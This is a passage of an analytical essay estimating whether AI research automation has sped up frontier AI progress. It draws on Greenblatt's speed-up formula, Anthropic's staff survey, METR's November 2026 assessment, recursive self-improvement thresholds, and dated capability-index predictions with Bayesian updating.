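speed of algorithmic progress = L^0.55 × E^0.45

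speed of overall progress = 2/3 × speed of algorithmic progress + 1/3

L is how many times faster the staff work, and E is how many times more compute they have for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both L and E doubles algorithmic progress. The second line reflects Greenblatt's guess that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs.

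If staff work four times as fast with the same compute, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55 (about 2.1) times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The table shows how much the choice of exponent changes the result.

| How much faster all staff work | Overall progress, labour exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
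|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 times | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 40 times | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

The formula gives the speed at a single moment and leaves out diminishing returns. If good ideas become harder to find, a team that doubles its speed once will get through the easy ideas sooner and then slow down again. AI's contribution to research must therefore keep growing for the faster trend to last.

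### The fourfold productivity survey

The most disputed figure comes from a survey Anthropic ran before announcing Claude Mythos Preview. According to gentic.news, the company asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much the model increased their output, and the median answer was about four times. Anthropic included the result in the model's system card, saying that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience.

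But Anthropic also concluded that the model was not close to doubling the overall pace of progress. It estimated that doubling the pace this way would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Greenblatt thinks a 5.3-fold gain would be enough, and he puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eightfold. For a 40-fold gain to only double progress in his formula, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, just below the range he considers plausible. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate.

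Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "four times as productive". Greenblatt's formula uses a quantity that is hard to estimate: how much faster all employees would have to work, in meetings and planning as well as programming, to be as happy without AI as with it. Respondents in a quick survey are more likely to consider how long last week's work would have taken without AI.

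Answers to the second question are much higher because people change what they work on. They take on low-value tasks that AI makes easy, and tasks they don't have the skills to do alone. An engineer who uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours works 12 times faster on that chart, but might never have made it without AI. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, Greenblatt guessed that answers to the second question would be between 3 and 20 at leading companies. His answer to the first question was 1.6, for engineering alone. He thought AI was making overall AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

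After the announcement, he estimated gains of 1.75 times for research engineering and 1.55 times for all work. The formula converts 1.55 into an overall speed-up of about 1.2 times, so his estimate of the effect on progress hardly changed. He had low confidence in these figures, and thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the gain closer to 1.5 times than to four.

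The survey is hard to judge because Anthropic did not publish the exact question or how long people spent on it. Greenblatt would have preferred a smaller survey of employees who understood the different definitions, ideally run by an outside organisation. METR (2026) similarly thought that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

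People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The experiment tested AI from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gain from Mythos Preview, but it shows that people can report a speedup when AI actually slowed them down.

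Experiments now tend to understate the gain from AI. METR (2026) found that its later study probably did so because it was missing the tasks AI would help with most and some of AI's heaviest users. METR attributed these gaps mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, though it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Since surveys tend to overstate the gain, there is a wide range of estimates for any single company.

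Anthropic credited the gains in Mythos Preview to human research, a claim most outsiders can't check. If the claim is right, the April jump is little evidence of AI's effect on research. Anthropic also argued that even if AI had caused the jump, earlier models would have been responsible. Greenblatt also objected to this argument, because if weaker models had already sped up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

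### METR's November assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is much better evidence than the survey because METR could compare what staff reported with how quickly the models had improved. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes its list of the data it received, which included:

- benchmark scores of unreleased models
- past improvements in the efficiency of pretraining and RL
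- training compute in different areas
- staff numbers, and which employees were behind which advances
- spending on AI agents over time
- staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees

Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive.

METR considered the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 alongside other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period starts in March 2024, so this speed-up would be on top of the faster trend that began that year.

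The 1.9-fold figure may reflect both a faster trend and a one-off jump. The old rate in Anthropic's figures from April was 13.6 points a year, so a 1.9-fold speed-up adds about 12 points over a year. Mythos Preview alone was 5.8 points above the old line. If that was a one-off jump, it accounts for almost half of the extra progress, and the underlying rate would still be about 1.5 times the old one.

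METR put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this is very uncertain. It also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it contributes a factor of about 1.7. In Greenblatt's formula, all staff would have to work about 3.8 times as fast to produce that, assuming that compute for experiments grew as usual. In April, he had guessed 1.55 times. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within six months, or his formula understates the effect of faster labour.

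In October, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, the Indian Express reports. That was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR took the figure from informal Slack polls and considered it very weak evidence. With Greenblatt's preferred exponent, a true 12-fold gain would make progress almost three times as fast, at the top of METR's range. It would match METR's estimate of AI's contribution only if labour's exponent were about 0.3. So either the staff overestimated their gains, or faster work contributes less to progress than Greenblatt thinks.

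*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, explains why METR's researchers had not expected so much acceleration. Ideas become harder to find, and progress depends partly on compute, so a clear speed-up would normally require a remarkable increase in other inputs. After seeing the internal data, most of the team accepted that the pace had roughly doubled, though some disagreements remained.

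They also listed reasons the estimate could be wrong. It may be too high because Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, or because the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate afterward look like an acceleration. It may be too low if some growth rates rose again in the most recent months, or because the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

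These possibilities are hard to weigh because some of the evidence is unpublished. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company could remove any non-public information. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say how much they depended on the removed material. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check why METR expected none of them to stop progress over the next year.

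Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had reason both to appear fast-moving and to avoid alarming regulators. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it access to their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Responding to the assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

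Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at about 1.7. METR explained that its estimate of 1.9 is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. All three figures fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't show that progress sped up further during the autumn.

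The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the overall pace as a "dramatic acceleration" that calls for closer attention to risk. A factor of 1.5 is clearly below that threshold, while METR's central estimate is almost at it. After reading the assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

### Whether Anthropic's internal charts show a change of pace

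Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. This R&D Automation Index, introduced in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index would be too high if those models overestimated AI's role.

By Amdahl's law, even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time, employees would be only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Greenblatt's formula converts this to overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. Most of the acceleration METR found must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Staff also told METR that research had sped up mainly through AI assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions so far.

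The index matters more for what may come next. If AI did 90% of the work, the same calculation would imply that employees were ten times as fast. Greenblatt warns that this can be far less useful than a tenfold speed-up, depending on how the work is counted. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on only six months of growth, and the remaining work is likely to be harder to automate than the first quarter of the work was.

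Research judgement is probably among the hardest parts of AI research to automate. Anthropic tested whether its best model could choose a better next step than a person had chosen in real research sessions. According to gentic.news, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This improvement is consistent with the rapid progress on TasteVal, but choosing a good next step is easier than deciding which problem deserves a year of work.

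Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes some of the company's productivity charts. It reports that the lines of code each engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Critics pointed out that several of the charts show a large step up when Mythos Preview arrived, with steady levels before and after, rather than a smooth rise.

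Critics argue that a productivity chart can reflect both how fast research is moving and how good the current model is. Anthropic treats productivity as a sign of research speed, reasoning that when engineers write more code, better models arrive sooner and write even more code. If that loop were strong, productivity should keep rising between major releases. But if Mythos Preview was better mainly because Anthropic trained it with much more compute, productivity would jump when it arrived and then stay flat. Further gains would then depend mainly on more compute, and writing ten times as much code would not make data centres open any sooner.

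The reply is that better training methods can substitute for compute. A method that needs half as much compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and efficiency has improved faster than training compute has grown. If AI helps researchers find such methods sooner, the same data centres produce better models. But researchers still need compute to find out which methods work, so the critics are partly right.

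METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which supports the reply, at least for the period since October 2025. The charts still don't prove that the feedback loop is strong, because we would expect a step followed by a plateau if staff quickly adopt each new model and then wait for the next one, whatever made the model better.

Ramez Naam likewise thinks the level of AI capability rose in 2026 but the rate of progress did not. Anthropic's public models up to September fit this lasting step reasonably well, and so does its unreleased Model 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, puts Model 2 only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index. At the old rate, a gain that size would take about six weeks, and Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, about a month after it released Mythos 5.

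Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic built it for internal use and may not have given it the usual range of general skills. But if Model 2's score is right, the evidence for a pace above the lasting step comes mostly from Models 3 and 4. Two models are little evidence for a new trend, and Anthropic finished both within about three months of Model 2.

### How strong the feedback loop is

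Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in staff or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified notation, their condition is

r × p × k > 1

- r is the return to research: the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%.
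- p is the proportional rise in research productivity when models improve by one ECI point.
- k is the number of ECI points gained per unit rise in the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, as in the formula that links capability to effective compute.

Multiplying the three shows how much an improvement grows or shrinks in one round of the loop. A better model makes research more productive, which makes algorithms more efficient, which makes the next model better. If the product is above 1, each round brings a larger improvement than the last.

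Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set k to 6.5, so the condition requires p to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate p at around 9%, based on the productivity gains that AI engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. The product of r, k and p is therefore about 0.59, below the threshold of 1, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

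A loop of this strength still matters. One extra point of capability leads to another 0.59 points, which lead to another 0.34, and so on, until the original point has become

1/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4 points

A one-off jump of six points would thus grow to about 14 points over several generations of models. Progress would then return to its old rate, but the gain would remain.

If staff and compute keep growing, the same multiplier applies to the rate of progress, so in the long run capabilities improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without the loop. This faster trend lasts as long as staff and compute keep growing, even though the loop is not self-sustaining. If their growth halved, the rate of progress would eventually halve too. METR's estimate of roughly doubled progress is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

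The threshold depends on uncertain inputs. In the table, research effort still triples each year, but the other two inputs vary. The last column shows how quickly the ECI would rise in each case if training compute grew fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | k | Required p | Implied ECI growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 6.5 | 15% | 16 points a year |
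| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4 | 15% | 13 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 12% | 15 |
| 10-fold | 6.5 | 7% | 24 |

The 9% estimate exceeds the threshold only under the last combination, which implies much faster ECI growth than Epoch AI has measured. The other three imply growth close to the measured 14 points a year, and under them the loop is too weak to sustain itself. So the conclusion is fairly robust to these two inputs, as long as 9% is about right.

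That figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from self-reported gains like those in Anthropic's surveys. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate p, from the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. Under their assumptions, p is 0.15 to 0.3 times that share. The share would have to be at least 50% for p to reach 15%, and 30% to 60% for p to reach even 9%. They think the share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which suggests that the loop is weaker than the surveys imply.

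The value of p may not stay low for long. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Growth this fast raises p, because AI does more of the research. It also means that total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency has not sped up to match, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and the threshold is higher.

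In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration a very loose first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also cites evidence that p has been rising. This matters more than p's current value because a constant p below the threshold gives a faster but steady trend, while a rising p means that the pace keeps increasing.

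### What could weaken the loop

A loop can start strongly and then run out, because AI helps much more with some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two steps that both use compute. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both steps start with an efficiency of 1, so overall efficiency, A, is 0.5. If AI makes the second step 100 times as efficient, A rises only to 0.99, which is not quite double. Further work on the second step then adds almost nothing until the first one improves. Some steps also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

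AI is most likely to speed up improvements that software can check first, such as making a model cheaper to run. A new architecture is harder to check because a design that works in a small experiment may fail in a full training run. If AI is now mainly making easily checked improvements, Anthropic's doubled pace could end when those run out. METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress, which is too short to rule this out.

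A lasting acceleration could also remain narrow. Models need only research-related skills to keep speeding up AI research, so they could improve ever faster at programming and optimisation while their other abilities advance at the old rate. Anthropic's index would then show a faster trend that most users of AI hardly notice. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was less certain about broader work.

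Developers also need time to train, test and deploy each model before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and shows that it must shrink rapidly towards zero for capabilities to reach infinity at a fixed date, as they do in the hyperbolic curve Epoch AI tested. Growth that never reaches infinity can still be faster than exponential. A three-month pretraining run limits how soon a better base model can contribute, although RL on an existing model takes less time.

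Better models can also strengthen the feedback loop by bringing in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next models better. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. At first sight, these rising growth rates suggest that the loop is accelerating.

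However, much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of total revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up that pace once it accounts for most of the total. Cunningham and colleagues also find that AI developers pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so compute depends less on revenue than the loop suggests. Investors can keep compute growing for a while after revenue slows, or cut it back while the models are still improving.

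## What later releases would have to show

The evidence on hardware and research speed doesn't settle whether the November models' lead will last, but the next models' scores can, because the three patterns predict different scores for the same dates. Those predictions differ little at first, so a reliable answer will probably take at least six months and more than one release.

### Dated predictions

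All three paths start from a score of 174 in mid-November 2026, about six points above the September line. In Epoch AI's table, that line rises 14.2 points a year and stands at 169.95 on 1 January 2027. It needs another 4.05 points to reach 174, which takes

4.05 / 14.2 = 0.285 years, or 104 days

The line therefore reaches 174 in mid-April 2027. In the simplest kind of temporary lead, no model clearly beats 174 before then.

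A lasting step adds 14 points a year to 174, and a trend twice as fast adds 28. By 1 May 2027, 0.46 years after mid-November, the two paths have reached

lasting step: 174 + 14 × 0.46 ≈ 180

faster trend: 174 + 28 × 0.46 ≈ 187

| Date | September line | Temporary lead | Lasting step | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 170 | 174 | 176 | 178 |
| 15 February 2027 | 172 | 174 | 178 | 181 |
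| 1 May 2027 | 175 | 175 | 180 | 187 |
| 15 November 2027 | 182 | 182 | 188 | 202 |

A temporary lead could also fade more slowly. If progress continues at half the old rate, the frontier reaches 177 by 1 May, and the old trend line does not catch up until September 2027.

These dates depend on which trend line we use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November, still compare Fable 5.2 with the trend from before GPT-6 Astra. Adding the newest records to the same kind of straight-line fit gives the following results.

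| Models in the fit | Points a year | Line reaches 174 | Line on 1 May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 records up to Claude Fable 5 | 14.2 | Mid-April 2027 | 175 |
| The same, plus GPT-6 Astra (169) | 15.0 | About 10 March | 176 |
| The same, plus GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 (174) | 15.9 | About 1 February | 178 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison for the November models, because it includes every earlier record but keeps Fable 5.2 from pulling up the line. It may still be slightly too steep, since GPT-6 Astra's 169 comes from a later edition of the index than the other 13 scores. The choice among the three lines hardly affects the lasting step, which reaches 180 to 181 by 1 May, or the faster trend, which reaches 187 to 189 by then.

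A long wait for the next record would also be evidence. Since September 2024, the longest gap between two record-setting models has been 104 days, from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The current wait will match that gap if no model has beaten 174 by 21 February 2027.

However, the wait may be deliberate. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points and 90 days is 3.5. A 90-day delay would lower the lasting step's prediction for 1 May from 180 to 177, the same as the prediction for a gently fading lead.

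If the new run takes three months, as outsiders assumed for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic can't start RL on the finished model until about April. Any model it releases before then will probably build on an existing base. A disappointing release from Anthropic in the spring would therefore be weak evidence of what its next pretraining run can achieve.

### How long a verdict takes

Under the old trend, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 is 166.2 to 176.4, which implies a standard deviation of about three points. The prediction for a lasting step is 176, just inside that interval, and the prediction for a faster trend is 178, just outside it. A January release is therefore unlikely to be strong evidence for any of the three.

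The gap between the lasting-step path and the faster-trend path grows by 14 points a year. The last column of the table gives the chance that a forecaster who sees one new score and picks the closer path will be wrong.

| Time after mid-November 2026 | Gap between the two paths | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of picking the wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 1.2 | 28% |
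| 6 months | 7 points | 2.3 | 12% |
| 1 year | 14 points | 4.7 | 1% |

A smaller speed-up takes longer to detect. If the new rate is 21 points a year instead of 28, the gap grows half as fast, and a forecaster needs a year to reduce the chance of error to 12%.

Waiting helps much less in distinguishing a temporary lead from a lasting step. Those two paths never differ by more than the original lead of about six points, or two standard deviations. Even years later, judging from a single score would give the wrong answer about 17% of the time. Telling them apart takes several releases, preferably from companies whose scores don't share errors.

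### An example of updating on one score

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a new score with what a forecaster already believed. The forecaster gives each pattern a prior probability, multiplies it by how well that pattern predicted the new score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With a standard deviation of three points, the second factor is

relative likelihood = exp(−(score − prediction)² / (2 × 3²))

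which is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls towards zero as the prediction gets worse.

Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 30% probability to a temporary lead, 40% to a lasting step and 30% to a faster trend. A new flagship model comes out in mid-February 2027 and scores 181. The probabilities and the score are invented.

| Pattern | Prior | Predicted score | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
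|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | 30% | 174 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Lasting step | 40% | 177.5 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 39% |
| Faster trend | 30% | 181 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 57% |

The score exactly matches the faster trend's prediction, but the forecaster should still give the lasting step a 39% chance. The temporary lead is nearly ruled out, though a gentler version of it, which predicts a score of about 176, would still have an 11% chance.

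The same kind of result three months later would be much stronger evidence. If the first new score came in mid-May and was 188, again exactly on the faster path, the same forecaster would put 92% on a faster trend and 8% on a lasting step.

The calculation treats the starting score of 174 as exact. If good luck in November raised that score by two points, the predictions for a lasting step and a faster trend should both be two points lower, and a score of 181 would favour the faster trend more strongly. Bad luck would have the opposite effect.

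### Which releases to count

An update like this is only as reliable as the score it uses. Forecasters should decide before a release whether its score will count as evidence, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept a high score and explain away a low one.

A new release's score and the earlier score it is compared with should come from the same edition of the index. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis and 169 in November. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the scores expected after three months from a lasting step and from a faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues give 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, so the five-point rise seems to be a comparison within one edition.

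Epoch AI also changed its method in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a version that gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved scores by only about one point on average, but that equals almost a month of progress.

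The new method may have a weakness at the top of the scale. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argues that the results depend on how the software treats perfect scores. The S-shaped curve behind the index never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and the software must replace it with a slightly lower number. On the original curve, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6/α units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9/α units above. The choice of replacement number affects the best models most, because they get most of the perfect scores.

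Test conditions also have to match. In results collected in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

A faster trend for the whole industry should appear in several companies' scores. In November, the best scores from Anthropic and OpenAI were each about six points above the September line, but Google's best, 169.8 for Gemini 4 Carbon, was only two points above it. If Google also reaches 180 by May, a single company's training run can't explain the result.

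Only models meant to be a company's best should count toward the trend. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found it slightly more capable than Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. TecAdmin lists GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Cheaper models like these can make AI much more useful without advancing the frontier, and a cheaper class may only be catching up with more capable models, as Anthropic's Opus models did in 2026.

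Ideally, we would also know how large each training run was. A score of 187 in May would be much better evidence of a faster trend if the model's training run was of ordinary size than if it was ten times larger than the last. Developers rarely publish these figures. A partial substitute is the perplexity of base models over time, which OpenAI has published and suggested as a measure of progress, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

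Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and lower is better. A sudden drop at one release, followed by slower improvement, would suggest a one-time gain in pretraining. If benchmark scores rose quickly while perplexity fell at its usual rate, reinforcement learning or other training after pretraining would be the more likely cause of the rise. A drop in perplexity wouldn't show that the pretraining run was larger, though, because better data and algorithms also lower it.

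Chip supply gives a rough check on the industry as a whole. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures show no sudden surge in hardware that would let every developer scale up faster than before.

Finally, different measures should agree. A score above trend on the ECI means more if METR's time horizon and tests of research skill also rise faster than expected. The evidence from GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. Mowshowitz reports that it set a record on TasteVal, above that test's trend, and scored 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%. But he warns that information about TasteVal may have leaked to the model, and that the independent researcher Gwern found serious problems with the test.

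Users were less impressed. At Every, a 30-person company that tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work, nobody who tested the model switched to it. Complaints about writing style or judgement limit what we can infer from the benchmark scores, though they don't show that the scores are wrong. Hong's tests of real work at Epoch AI are another reason for caution.

By early December 2026, no new release had met these conditions. *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November, but this small open model scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Fable 5.2 scores 65.

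Grok 4.8, from Elon Musk's AI company, is in a limited trial, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a Japanese news summary. Grok 4.6 scored 156 on the ECI in August, eight points below the September line. Its successor would need to gain 18 points in about four months to match the November models, and matching them would mainly show that the company had caught up. According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 reached ChatGPT's chat window on 23 November, but that was a wider rollout of existing models and shouldn't count as a release.

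### How Todd's five indicators turned out

In spring 2026, Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months. Two initially pointed away from an acceleration, one now points towards it, and two are unresolved.

| Indicator | Sign of an acceleration | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon | About 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| Next one or two big releases on the ECI | Above trend | Close to trend until September, then about six points above in November |
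| Anthropic's revenue | Continues to grow about tenfold a year | Unresolved |
| AI's effect on research speed | Better estimates show a large effect | METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| Price of renting chips | Keeps rising | Unresolved |

The result on the second indicator changed over time. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were less than two points above the September line, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were both about two points below it. A forecaster who applied Todd's test on schedule would have concluded that progress had not sped up. The November models put that conclusion in doubt, so one or two releases are too few to settle the question.

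Revenue is Todd's favourite measure because it is the hardest to game. Customers will not keep paying for a model that only does well on tests. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this was unlikely to continue, because Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve so much demand and could raise its prices only so far.

It is unclear whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year (78% a quarter) or will slow to OpenAI's rate of about 37% a quarter. Anthropic's accounts should make this easier to check from now on, since Mowshowitz's *AI #195* dates its stock market listing to 19 November.

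Even good revenue figures would be indirect evidence about the pace of AI progress. Customers pay for what models can do now, so revenue follows the level of capability more closely than its rate of growth. After a one-off jump, companies may need a year or more to find uses for the better model, so revenue can keep accelerating long after capability growth has returned to its old rate. Revenue also changes when a company cuts prices, takes customers from a rival or runs out of chips.

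Todd bases his argument for watching chip prices on the value of the work AI can do. In spring, renting an Nvidia H100 cost around $2 an hour, and he estimated that one chip could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If those workers could fully replace American office staff at $50 an hour, the chip could be worth up to $500 an hour. Rental prices have historically fallen by about 30% a year as newer chips replaced older ones, but they had just risen 30% in four months. A continued rise would suggest that the value of AI work was growing faster than the supply of chips.

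Todd also saw a simpler explanation in the popularity of Anthropic's new tools for programming and office work. He estimated that they could do an hour-long coding task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. At those prices, demand for chips can rise sharply even if models stop improving.

Rental prices depend on supply as well. They can rise because chip production falls behind. They can also fall during a real acceleration, because new data centres open or better software gets more work out of each chip. Four months of rising prices is too short a record to separate these causes. Revenue and rental prices are most useful as checks over a year or longer, after the direct measures have shown a change.

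### How the answer changes forecasts

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In spring 2026, Todd expected something like AGI, followed by rapid self-improvement, within three to four years if existing trends continued and within one to two if progress accelerated.

Suppose a milestone requires a fixed ECI score that the September line would reach in November 2030. If the recent lead is temporary, that date stays the same. If it is a lasting step, the milestone arrives five months earlier, in June 2030. If the trend is 28 points a year, it arrives more than two years earlier, in late summer 2028. The last estimate assumes that the new rate continues, although hardware limits could slow it from 2028. All three assume that a single score can stand for the milestone.

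Forecasts disagree by much more than the five months from a lasting step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and compute-based models mostly point to the 2030s for AGI. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task, and rewording such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. One strong release should hardly change a long-range forecast unless it is evidence of a faster trend.

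Even the smaller differences matter for near-term planning. By November 2027, the faster trend is 14 points above the lasting step. If five points still correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, models on the faster trend would complete tasks about seven times as long as models on the lasting step would.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several scenarios and agree in advance on observable events that would make them reconsider. Their two examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. But models can reach either level without any change in the rate of progress. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about one working week in September 2026 and the frontier doubles every 110 days, models will reach two weeks in late December and four weeks in April 2027 on the existing trend.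 Planners who want to detect a change of pace should record the date on which the current trend would reach each level, and reconsider their forecasts if models get there well before then.
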